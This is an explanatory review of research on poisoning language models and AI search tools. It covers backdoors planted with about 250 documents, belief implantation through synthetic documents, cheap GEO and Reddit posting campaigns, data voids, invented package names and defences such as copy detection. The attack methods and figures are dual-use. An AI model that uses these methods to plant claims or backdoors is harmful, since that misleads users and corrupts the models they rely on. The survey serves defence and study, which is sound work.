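In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested whether planting medical misinformation in training data changes a model's answers. They used The Pile, a training dataset that includes medical literature. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles of medical misinformation with AI in 24 hours. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

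Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, and more than 10% when it made up 0.01%. Ten times as much planted text therefore produced far fewer than ten times as many harmful answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary patients' questions might produce fewer harmful answers.

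The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, probably because a benchmark averages results over many subjects, while the planted text concerned only a few. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) observed something similar in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and compared it with a model trained on true statements about the same cities. The model trained on false statements scored 0.31 percentage points lower on a test of 14,042 general questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

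As a remedy, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check leaves the model unchanged and needs a reliable database, which many fields don't have.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share?

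Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that planted text must make up the same share of a larger collection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for a different kind of attack, a backdoor, which makes a model behave in a certain way only when the input contains a particular trigger. The planted documents taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

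The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

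The difference between the two assumptions grows with the size of the collection. The last column of this table uses the share from the vaccine test and articles of 500 tokens each.

| Training tokens | Documents needed if the number is fixed | Documents needed if the share is fixed at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 250 | 2,000 |
| 2 trillion | 250 | 40,000 |
| 20 trillion | 250 | 400,000 |

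The 250 in the lower two rows is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues stopped at 260 billion tokens. Later experiments that pretrained models from scratch used smaller models, so they don't extend the result.

Frequency matching may explain why clean text fails to dilute a backdoor. If the trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, gibberish follows it every time, however much other text there is, so the model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. Advice on a much-discussed subject is different because genuine text competes with the planted text. According to Kowatek, the 60 medical topics studied by Alber and colleagues average well over 200,000 mentions each in The Pile.

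Jia and colleagues' counts in Dolma show how much the effect of planted text can vary by subject. Adding 250 supporting documents would raise the support ratio for magnet therapy from 66% to 77%. The same number would raise the ratio for a link between vaccines and autism by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and it would take around 54,000 added documents to bring the two sides level. For a new product with 20 genuine pages, 250 planted ones would make up 93% of the text. On this reasoning, the total size of the collection matters much less than the amount of text on the same subject.

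The brand experiment allows a rough check of whether the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of it, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The amount therefore predicted the shift much better than the share did, even without a trigger. But the clean models had hardly any preference between the names to begin with, so the planted text did not have to change an established answer.

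Share does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a portion of the training text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

Δ = Cεᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

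### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Researchers also implant false beliefs in models to study how models hold them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues further trained a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B, on AI-written articles, reports and other documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They implanted 24 such claims, one at a time, usually with 40,000 documents each.

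The model typically began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When the total stayed at 40,000, using more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked well for plausible claims.

Plausible false claims were easier to plant. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model often maintained plausible claims through several rounds of argument with another model. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law held up less well. The model used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

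The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removed them altogether, the model accepted the claims about as readily. Li and colleagues had found a preference for newspaper style, but their training texts contradicted one another. When all the documents agree, as they did in Slocum and colleagues' study, there is no conflict between sources to resolve.

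These numbers don't show how many web pages would change a model's advice. The documents were concentrated in a separate stage after the model's other training, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In pretraining they would be scattered among billions of other documents, some of which might contradict them.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on varying mixes of true and false statements about 52 facts, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. That rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

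### Repeating a false claim and acting on it

A model that repeats a planted claim may still not use it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its models could recall implanted facts when asked directly but often did not use them in other tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu measured the gap with a guessing game. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. A model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities.

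When tested directly, the models scored the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. Direct questions therefore greatly exaggerated the effect on decisions, but they could also miss it. After training on fewer false statements, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first for some countries, yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

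Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires asserted that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

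Most of the questions didn't mention arson, so the planted story could appear without prompting. The effect varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this stage of training, a far larger share than planted comments could plausibly reach in a web-scale collection.

### Does later training remove the effect?

Results conflict on how well later training removes the effects of planted text. Instruction tuning removed most of the brand preferences in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test the full sequence of later training a chatbot receives. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

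In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive every later stage of clean training and were stronger in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters tested. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that neither later adjustments nor retrieval solved the data poisoning problem in the medical study by Alber and colleagues.

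These experiments differ in the behaviour planted, the amount of text and the stage of training when it was added, so we can't tell from them which difference matters. Correcting the specific claim doesn't always undo its effects. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the true capitals again, the models' direct answers recovered but their decisions in the game did not.

### Which subjects look exposed?

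The strongest evidence concerns backdoors, which a few hundred documents can create in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But a backdoor changes the advice only for people whose input contains the trigger.

For ordinary advice, subjects with little genuine text look most exposed. This follows from frequency matching and fits the finding that planted text easily created brand preferences where the models had almost none. Slocum and colleagues' results also fit, because the model accepted false claims most readily when it had already given them a fairly high probability. However, Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialized ones. They studied few facts, though, and trained only on statements about them, with no genuine web text mixed in. A better test would plant equal numbers of documents about rare and common subjects in one large collection,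 then give the model its full later training.

Well-established facts with a lot of supporting text look better protected, but the evidence for this is also indirect. The vaccine experiment is a reason for caution, because 2,000 articles had a measurable effect even though people write an enormous amount about vaccines. A heavily discussed subject can also include narrow questions that few people have addressed. Magnet therapy for arthritis is probably among the more vulnerable topics, because little has been written about it and most of that text would agree with a planted claim.

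## Can planted posts and pages change answers that draw on web search?

A planted page can change an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it (added it to the database it searches) and returned it for a user's question, which can happen within hours. Planted training text is slower because it has no effect until a developer trains and releases a new model, and most of it never reaches a released model.

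Companies sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems mention or recommend something. Much GEO is ordinary marketing, such as making an accurate product page easier to find, but the same services can spread invented claims. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a Chinese provider $14 to promote an imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes, the provider had put 13 posts on five public sites. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details that it hadn't given before the purchase. This was a single purchase, so it shows that spreading a false claim this way can be cheap, but not how often it works.

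A planted claim has to get through two stages, so its chance of appearing in an answer is

P(search returns the page) × P(model uses the claim, if the search returns the page)

The formula assumes that the model wouldn't have made the claim anyway. Publishing more copies could raise either probability, but only a rise in the second could mean that the model treats the number of mentions as evidence.

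### An invented concept on ten live search tools

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in April 2026 on ten publicly available AI search tools. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Grok) and six mainly serve the Chinese-language web. The researchers wrote articles on three topics: an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They posted an article on each topic to nine sites, chosen mainly because the tools already cited them often. Every article contained made-up names and figures so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They asked the tools about the topics every day for a week.

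| Topic | Tools that cited a planted article | Answers citing one, after a tool's first citation | Answers repeating its invented details, after a tool's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages exclude tools that never cited a planted article and, for the other tools, the days before their first citation. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its details. If those answers were divided about evenly among the topics, roughly 39% of the answers about the concept cited a planted article, compared with 5% for the opinion and 9% for the keyboard.

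Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, gives the number of tools as four, counting only the English-language ones. All four cited the concept. Only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and none cited the keyboard.

Competition from other pages may explain the difference. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but many people have written about AI and programming jobs. The keyboard was also made up, but a question about which keyboard to buy brings up real products that compete with it. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition.

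They also tried ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park, with three posts on each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least some answers. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post. Planting therefore worked fairly consistently for things nobody else had described, although DeepSeek cited none of the planted articles in either round.

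Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. After the researchers deleted their articles at 11 days, Doubao kept citing the ones about the concept until the tests ended four days later.

These figures measure how often answers cited planted pages or repeated their details, not whether the answers presented those details as true. An answer that cited a planted page but warned that no other source confirmed it would still count as a success.

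### Short comments in simulated searches

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied agents that run many searches on one question and write a long report with sources. They used a simulation because testing on live systems can mislead real users. The agents choose their own search queries, so an outsider can't predict them, but the researchers found that differently worded questions on a topic often led to the same Reddit threads and videos. In one agent, a single YouTube video came up for all 11 questions in a set about product comparisons.

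Someone could therefore add a comment to a page that agents already read, without having to get a new page into the search results. To simulate this without posting anything online, the researchers intercepted search results before they reached three open-source agents. Whenever a chosen page came up, they added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to its search snippet, the short extract under a result. The table shows the results for 176 questions on 11 topics, with one altered page per topic for each agent.

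| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented item, if the page was returned | Report named the invented item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's headline success rate of 38% to 51% covers only the runs in which the planted words reached the agent (the middle column of results). Over all runs, the success rate was 22% to 37%.

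The researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. The planted words made up 0.5% to 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented item. So small an addition would hardly have affected an agent that weighed claims by how much text supported them. But these reports often list several options, and in one example an invented restaurant near Austin appeared after several real ones. Getting onto such a list is much easier than overturning a well-supported answer.

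Success also depended on the topic. When the page came up, the agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. There were few reports on each topic.

The simulation probably overstates the danger in some ways. It assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and, in the main test, that the search engine would show it in the snippet. The agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now several generations old.

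404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* applies the finding to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues only counted the sources cited in those systems' reports. They didn't attack the systems, because that would have meant posting false text online. Pages written by ordinary users made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are to planted text.

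### Peptide sellers and an imaginary wristband

Some companies are already planting posts to try to change chatbots' answers. In June, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling these products were covertly promoting them on the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Their account is evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show whether any answers changed, because moderators can't see how posts affect chatbots.

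For their simulation, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 questions from supplement forums and planted a mention of a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 of the reports (10% of the total) named the compound.

The best-known commercial case comes from China. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV's annual World Consumer Rights Day investigation showed an industry insider using GEO software bought online to promote a made-up wristband called the Apollo-9. According to the broadcast text carried by Huanqiu, the software wrote more than ten articles and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. Relying on one of the planted articles, it praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it for older users.

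Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, reports that the wristband later appeared on AI-generated lists of "top picks", ahead of real products. This result is more impressive than the first, because a request for a good wristband has many genuine answers, while a question about the Apollo-9 has none. Jungco attributes it to a coordinated flood of fake content. But both the question and the amount of planted text had changed since the first test, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much the extra articles helped.

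Chinese state media call the practice "AI poisoning", according to China Media Project (2026). The term can be confusing because the demonstration changed a model's search results, not what it had learned in training.

The trade continued after the broadcast. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that providers had mostly changed their vocabulary and now offered services such as "source management". It also describes a little-known liquor brand that used small websites to publish articles claiming it had outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several AI platforms then listed the brand in their top ten.

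Providers typically claim success if a chatbot leaves out the client's brand before a campaign but mentions it when asked the same question afterward. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next and the provider can choose which questions to ask. A fairer test would repeat each question many times and include similar brands that had no campaign.

### Data voids

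A data void is a search query for which little or no reliable material exists. Whoever publishes first can supply nearly all the text a model finds for that query.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately planted a page describing himself as the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. He wrote the article for a personal website in 20 minutes, according to *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (Germain, 2026). Within 24 hours, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Search Engine Journal notes that the query was niche.

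Voids can also mislead models when nobody intends it. According to The Decoder, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results, described "Kyloren syndrome" as a real disease. A blogger had invented it in 2017 for a hoax unrelated to AI.

In another case, a researcher posted fake papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. NDTV reports that chatbots treated the condition as real even though the papers contained statements such as "this entire paper is made up". The chatbots began to change their answers after the researcher explained the hoax online and accurate text about it existed.

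There were too few mentions for their number to explain these mistakes. The models failed to check their sources. A careful reader would have noticed that the hot dog ranking came from one personal website, or that the papers' own text identified them as fiction.

An official source doesn't always keep planted claims out of AI answers. The marketing software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, gave it an official question-and-answer page, and planted conflicting stories on other sites. PPC Land reports that nearly all of the eight AI tools tested used the planted stories, even though the official page denied them. The writer Roger Montti argued that Ahrefs had misunderstood what its results meant. The planted stories may have been used because they supplied details that answered the questions, while the official page mostly just denied them. If so, the answers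 depended more on how relevant the text was than on how common the claim was.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether data voids also explain a more serious case, that of the Pravda network. This group of websites republishes millions of pro-Kremlin articles a year in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant to influence AI models through sheer volume.

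NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller problem in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Across the four chatbots they tested, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often with a warning that the information was disputed. The references mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered, so they blamed these data voids rather than a successful campaign to influence the models.

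The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed a claim was true or asked for help spreading it. A test like this shows how chatbots can fail under pressure, while more neutral questions give a better idea of what ordinary users see. Both tests used models that are now out of date.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have a page on any given obscure subject, so its volume can matter by filling many data voids with a page or two each, rather than by outnumbering reliable sources on a single question. To separate these effects, researchers could compare claims that have the same number of Pravda articles but different amounts of reputable coverage, and then claims that have the same amount of reputable coverage but different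 numbers of Pravda articles. If only the reputable coverage affected the answers, the data void explanation would be much stronger.

Other governments have funded mass publishing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, ostensibly run by a US think tank, that published more than half a million words in nine days as part of an Israeli-funded effort to make chatbots argue for Israel. Those figures don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

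### Package names that models invent

Coding models can create a data void themselves. When a model writes a program, it sometimes refers to a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns the name can upload a malicious package under that name to a public code-sharing site. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion may install it.

The attack depends on models making the same mistake repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models did not exist. The researchers then reran prompts that had produced an invented name ten more times each, and in 43% of cases the same name came back every time. The models are several generations old, so current rates may be quite different.

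Discussion volume plays no direct part here, because nobody has written about a package that doesn't exist. Looking up the name offers some protection until someone registers it. After that, an agent that only checks whether the package exists will find it.

### What extra copies add

GEO sellers often promote volume. One told CCTV that clients have to keep feeding models content in bulk, according to Huanqiu. Sellers who charge for content have a reason to say this, but some independent experts also think repetition helps. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Beijing Youth Daily that a model can more easily present a claim as a consensus when many apparently separate sources repeat it. In the same article, Wang Sheng of the news site People's Daily Online pointed out that AI companies filter and weight the pages they collect, so low-quality promotional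 articles may have no influence.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of volume by inventing six similar high-tech products and publishing a different number of articles about each on one Chinese site. They then asked all ten tools five questions about each product and counted the citations.

| Articles published | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
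| 5 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Twenty articles got about five times as many citations as a single article. But an answer can cite several articles, so the total could rise even if no more answers mentioned the product. The researchers acknowledge that the products and publication times also differed. The pattern also varied across tools. Google's AI search cited only the products with the fewest articles, and ChatGPT cited none of them.

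The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues wrote two matching articles with conflicting claims. They put one on a site that AI tools often cite and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site showed up first in all five cases. They then added more posts on the other sites. The most successful of those sites needed 20 posts before any tool used one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. Publishing more copies on the same site may achieve nothing if searches never return its pages.

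In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, planting the text on three pages instead of one raised the share of all reports naming the invented item from 31% to 41% for Co-STORM, from 37% to 46% for STORM and from 22% to 33% for OmniThink. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the gain came from the search returning at least one altered page more often. For Co-STORM, most of it came from a rise in the share of reports naming the item once an altered page had come up, from 51% to 62%. The Co-STORM result would fit the finding by Schuster and colleagues that repeated text influences models, although an agent that retrieves the planted text more than once also has more chances to include it.

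In these experiments, the planted text mostly described something new or added an item to a list. Neither team varied the number of planted pages arguing against a well-supported answer, such as the newer advice on changing passwords. Nine planted articles had little effect on answers about programmers' jobs, a topic with plenty of other text, but the experiment can't show whether ninety would have had a larger effect.

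## What can reduce the influence of sheer volume?

Remedies can be applied at any stage between the web page and the model's answer. Most involve the same problem of telling ten independent sources from one source that nine others have copied.

### Filtering and weighting the training text

In the training example, 800 of 1,000 passages recommended changing passwords every 90 days and 200 gave the newer advice. Suppose 640 of the 800 are word-for-word copies of 40 policy templates. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, would keep one copy of each template and leave 200 passages on each side. But if every company had reworded its template, the software would find no copies and the old rule would keep its 80% share. The software that Metales and colleagues tested missed every article that a language model had reworded.

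Developers also use quality filters, programs that score pages and discard the worst. The scores often measure something other than truth. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes one filter trained on 450,000 web samples that a language model had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A clear, well-organised page recommending the 90-day rule could get a high score.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of filtering training text on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Keeping the top-scoring 70% of documents raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 37.8%. Training on 50% more text without the extra filter raised the score by the same amount. The original text had already passed through the same filter once, so a first pass might help more. With about 800 questions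 and one training run per method, the gain could be due to chance.

A developer can instead repeat reliable documents. If ten of the 200 passages with the newer advice come from official bodies, the developer would have to include each of those ten about 61 times to make the two sides equal (190 + 10 × 61 = 800). The developer would also have to know which sources are reliable on this subject. Official advice once favored scheduled changes too, so repeating it then would have strengthened the old rule.

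### Source labels

Language models usually learn from documents without source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that a model therefore has to tell sources apart mainly by their style. With labels, it could learn that one website recommends the 90-day rule and another advises against it, instead of merging the two into one overall frequency.

Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model's average score on ten tests rose from 55.7% to 56.7%, which matched a model trained on 50% more text. On TruthfulQA, Gao's model scored 38.5%, slightly above a model trained on filtered text.

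The labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source, since scrambled addresses also helped. They don't show which group is right. Users can steer a model trained this way by putting an address before a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address before each question and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses also improved scores, which suggests that a planted page might gain influence from a trustworthy-sounding domain name, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

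In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn for itself which labels to trust. They gave famous people random aliases. Some training documents defined an alias, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, while others contained questions and answers about "xyz". Every definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always matched the answers in the other documents, and definitions with the second never did.

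The model then trained on new definitions, some with each label, without any questions and answers. It learned more from those with the reliable label. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was greater in larger ones. In a test that asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a new label than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

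In this experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training text, so a source that corrects popular errors could lose influence. Li and colleagues' made-up newspapers raise the same concern.

### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues, who found that a repeated table could outweigh a government source, also tried to train this tendency out of a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher. The version in training saw some prompts with each table once (U) and others with one table repeated (R), and had to match the teacher's answers to U in both cases. The training procedure minimized

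0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

This, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 percentage points when a government agency and a social media account disagreed. The model mostly kept its original preferences between sources, including for types of source it hadn't seen in this training. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings, where copies are rewritten articles.

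### Estimating source accuracy and truth together

A search tool can also discount copies before the model reads them. Database researchers developed truth-discovery algorithms for conflicting web data. These algorithms estimate both which sources are accurate and which claims are true. Each estimate depends on the other, so the algorithm starts with a guess and updates the two in turn. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison of such methods, cites an early example, *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, by Yin, Han and Yu.

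*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) added copy detection. In its example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A lists all five correctly. D copies C exactly, and E copies C but introduces an error.

| Researcher | A (all correct) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
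| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because each of C's mistakes gets three votes. If each source's accuracy is then estimated by how often it agrees with the winning answer, C and D score five out of five, E scores four and A only two. An algorithm that used these scores to give C, D and E more weight would repeat the same mistakes with more confidence.

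Copy detection works because a question has one true answer but many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Suppose sources C and D are each right 40% of the time, and each question has five equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, the chance that they give the same true answer is 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), and the chance that they give the same false one is 0.072 (0.6 × 0.6/5).

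Now suppose that one of them copies the other 80% of the time and otherwise answers independently. The two chances become

- same true answer: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.352
- same false answer: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.072 = 0.494

Each true answer they share therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 0.352/0.16, or 2.2, while each shared mistake multiplies them by 0.494/0.072, or about 6.9. C and D share two true answers and three mistakes. If copying and independence were initially equally likely, the odds of copying become roughly 1,600 to 1. The same method gives a probability of about 99% for copying between E and either C or D, but only about 9% for copying between A and B, which share no mistakes.

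C's vote then counts in full. D's vote is weighted by the probability that it is independent of C's, which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.999, or 0.20. E's is weighted by the probability that it is independent of both C's and D's, which is 0.04. Together the three count as 1.24 votes, against 1.93 for A and B, so the algorithm now gets Dewitt and Halevy right.

Carey is harder. BEA still leads with 1.24 votes to one each for UC Irvine and AT&T, so the algorithm also has to weight the sources by accuracy. If there are five wrong answers, a source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of its answer by 5p/(1 − p). If A is right 97% of the time, B 60% and C 40%, these factors are 162, 7.5 and 3.3. UC Irvine then has about a 92% probability of being correct.

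This calculation used the correct answers to set the accuracies and identify the shared mistakes. The real procedure starts by assuming equal accuracies, then repeatedly estimates copying, true answers and accuracies until the estimates stabilize.

Dong and colleagues tested copy detection on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote among the bookstores was right for 71%. Weighting their votes by accuracy raised this to 79%, copy detection alone raised it to 83%, and both together raised it to 87%. Being copied often was a poor sign of quality. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others were most likely to have copied was right for 58% of the books.

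Web advice is messier than lists of authors. The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions, and even in this test fewer than 1% of bookstore pairs had ten or more books in common. A new site with one planted page gives it almost nothing to compare. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that copy detection doesn't work when sources copy a good source, because they share few mistakes. Those undetected copies would do harm in the rare cases where the good source is wrong.

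A more serious failure occurs when the algorithm is wrong about which answers are true. If a correct minority agrees on several answers that the algorithm has marked as false, their agreement looks like shared mistakes, so the algorithm treats them as copiers and gives their votes even less weight.

### Weighting and separating sources during search

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted truth discovery to AI search. Their system first has a model answer a set of factual questions separately from each source's documents. It takes a weighted vote on each question, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, and repeats the process with the new weights. When a user later asks a question, the system consults the four most reliable sources that have relevant information.

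The estimates were fairly close to fact-checkers' verdicts for two politicians and a social media account. The system estimated that 17.5% of one politician's collected claims were true, and the fact-checkers' figure was 16.5%. In a test with nine sources, some of them right only 10% of the time, an unweighted vote failed once there were more than four such sources. Hwang and colleagues' system did much better. But its first vote gives every source the same weight, so if most sources tell the same lies, it could end up giving more weight to the wrong ones. It also doesn't check for copying. The researchers warn that specialized topics offer too few sources for cross-checking, and that someone could hack an account with a good record.

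Another approach limits the damage any one document can do. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question from each retrieved document alone. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks contradictions. The system then writes the final answer from the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If there is a tie, it chooses the group with higher-ranked documents.

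Shen and colleagues tested the defence on questions about recent events by planting instructions to the model in one of ten documents. When that document was ranked first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 49% without the defence and from 76% to 70% with it. Their proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents, or just under half if the second model never misses or invents a contradiction. They write that no accurate defence is possible without some limit on the share of documents an attacker controls.

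That makes the method unsuitable for the office manager's search. The nine blog posts are the largest consistent group, so the system would discard the one official page before the model wrote its answer. Ranking wouldn't help, because it only breaks ties. The problem is worse in a data void, where most search results may be planted.

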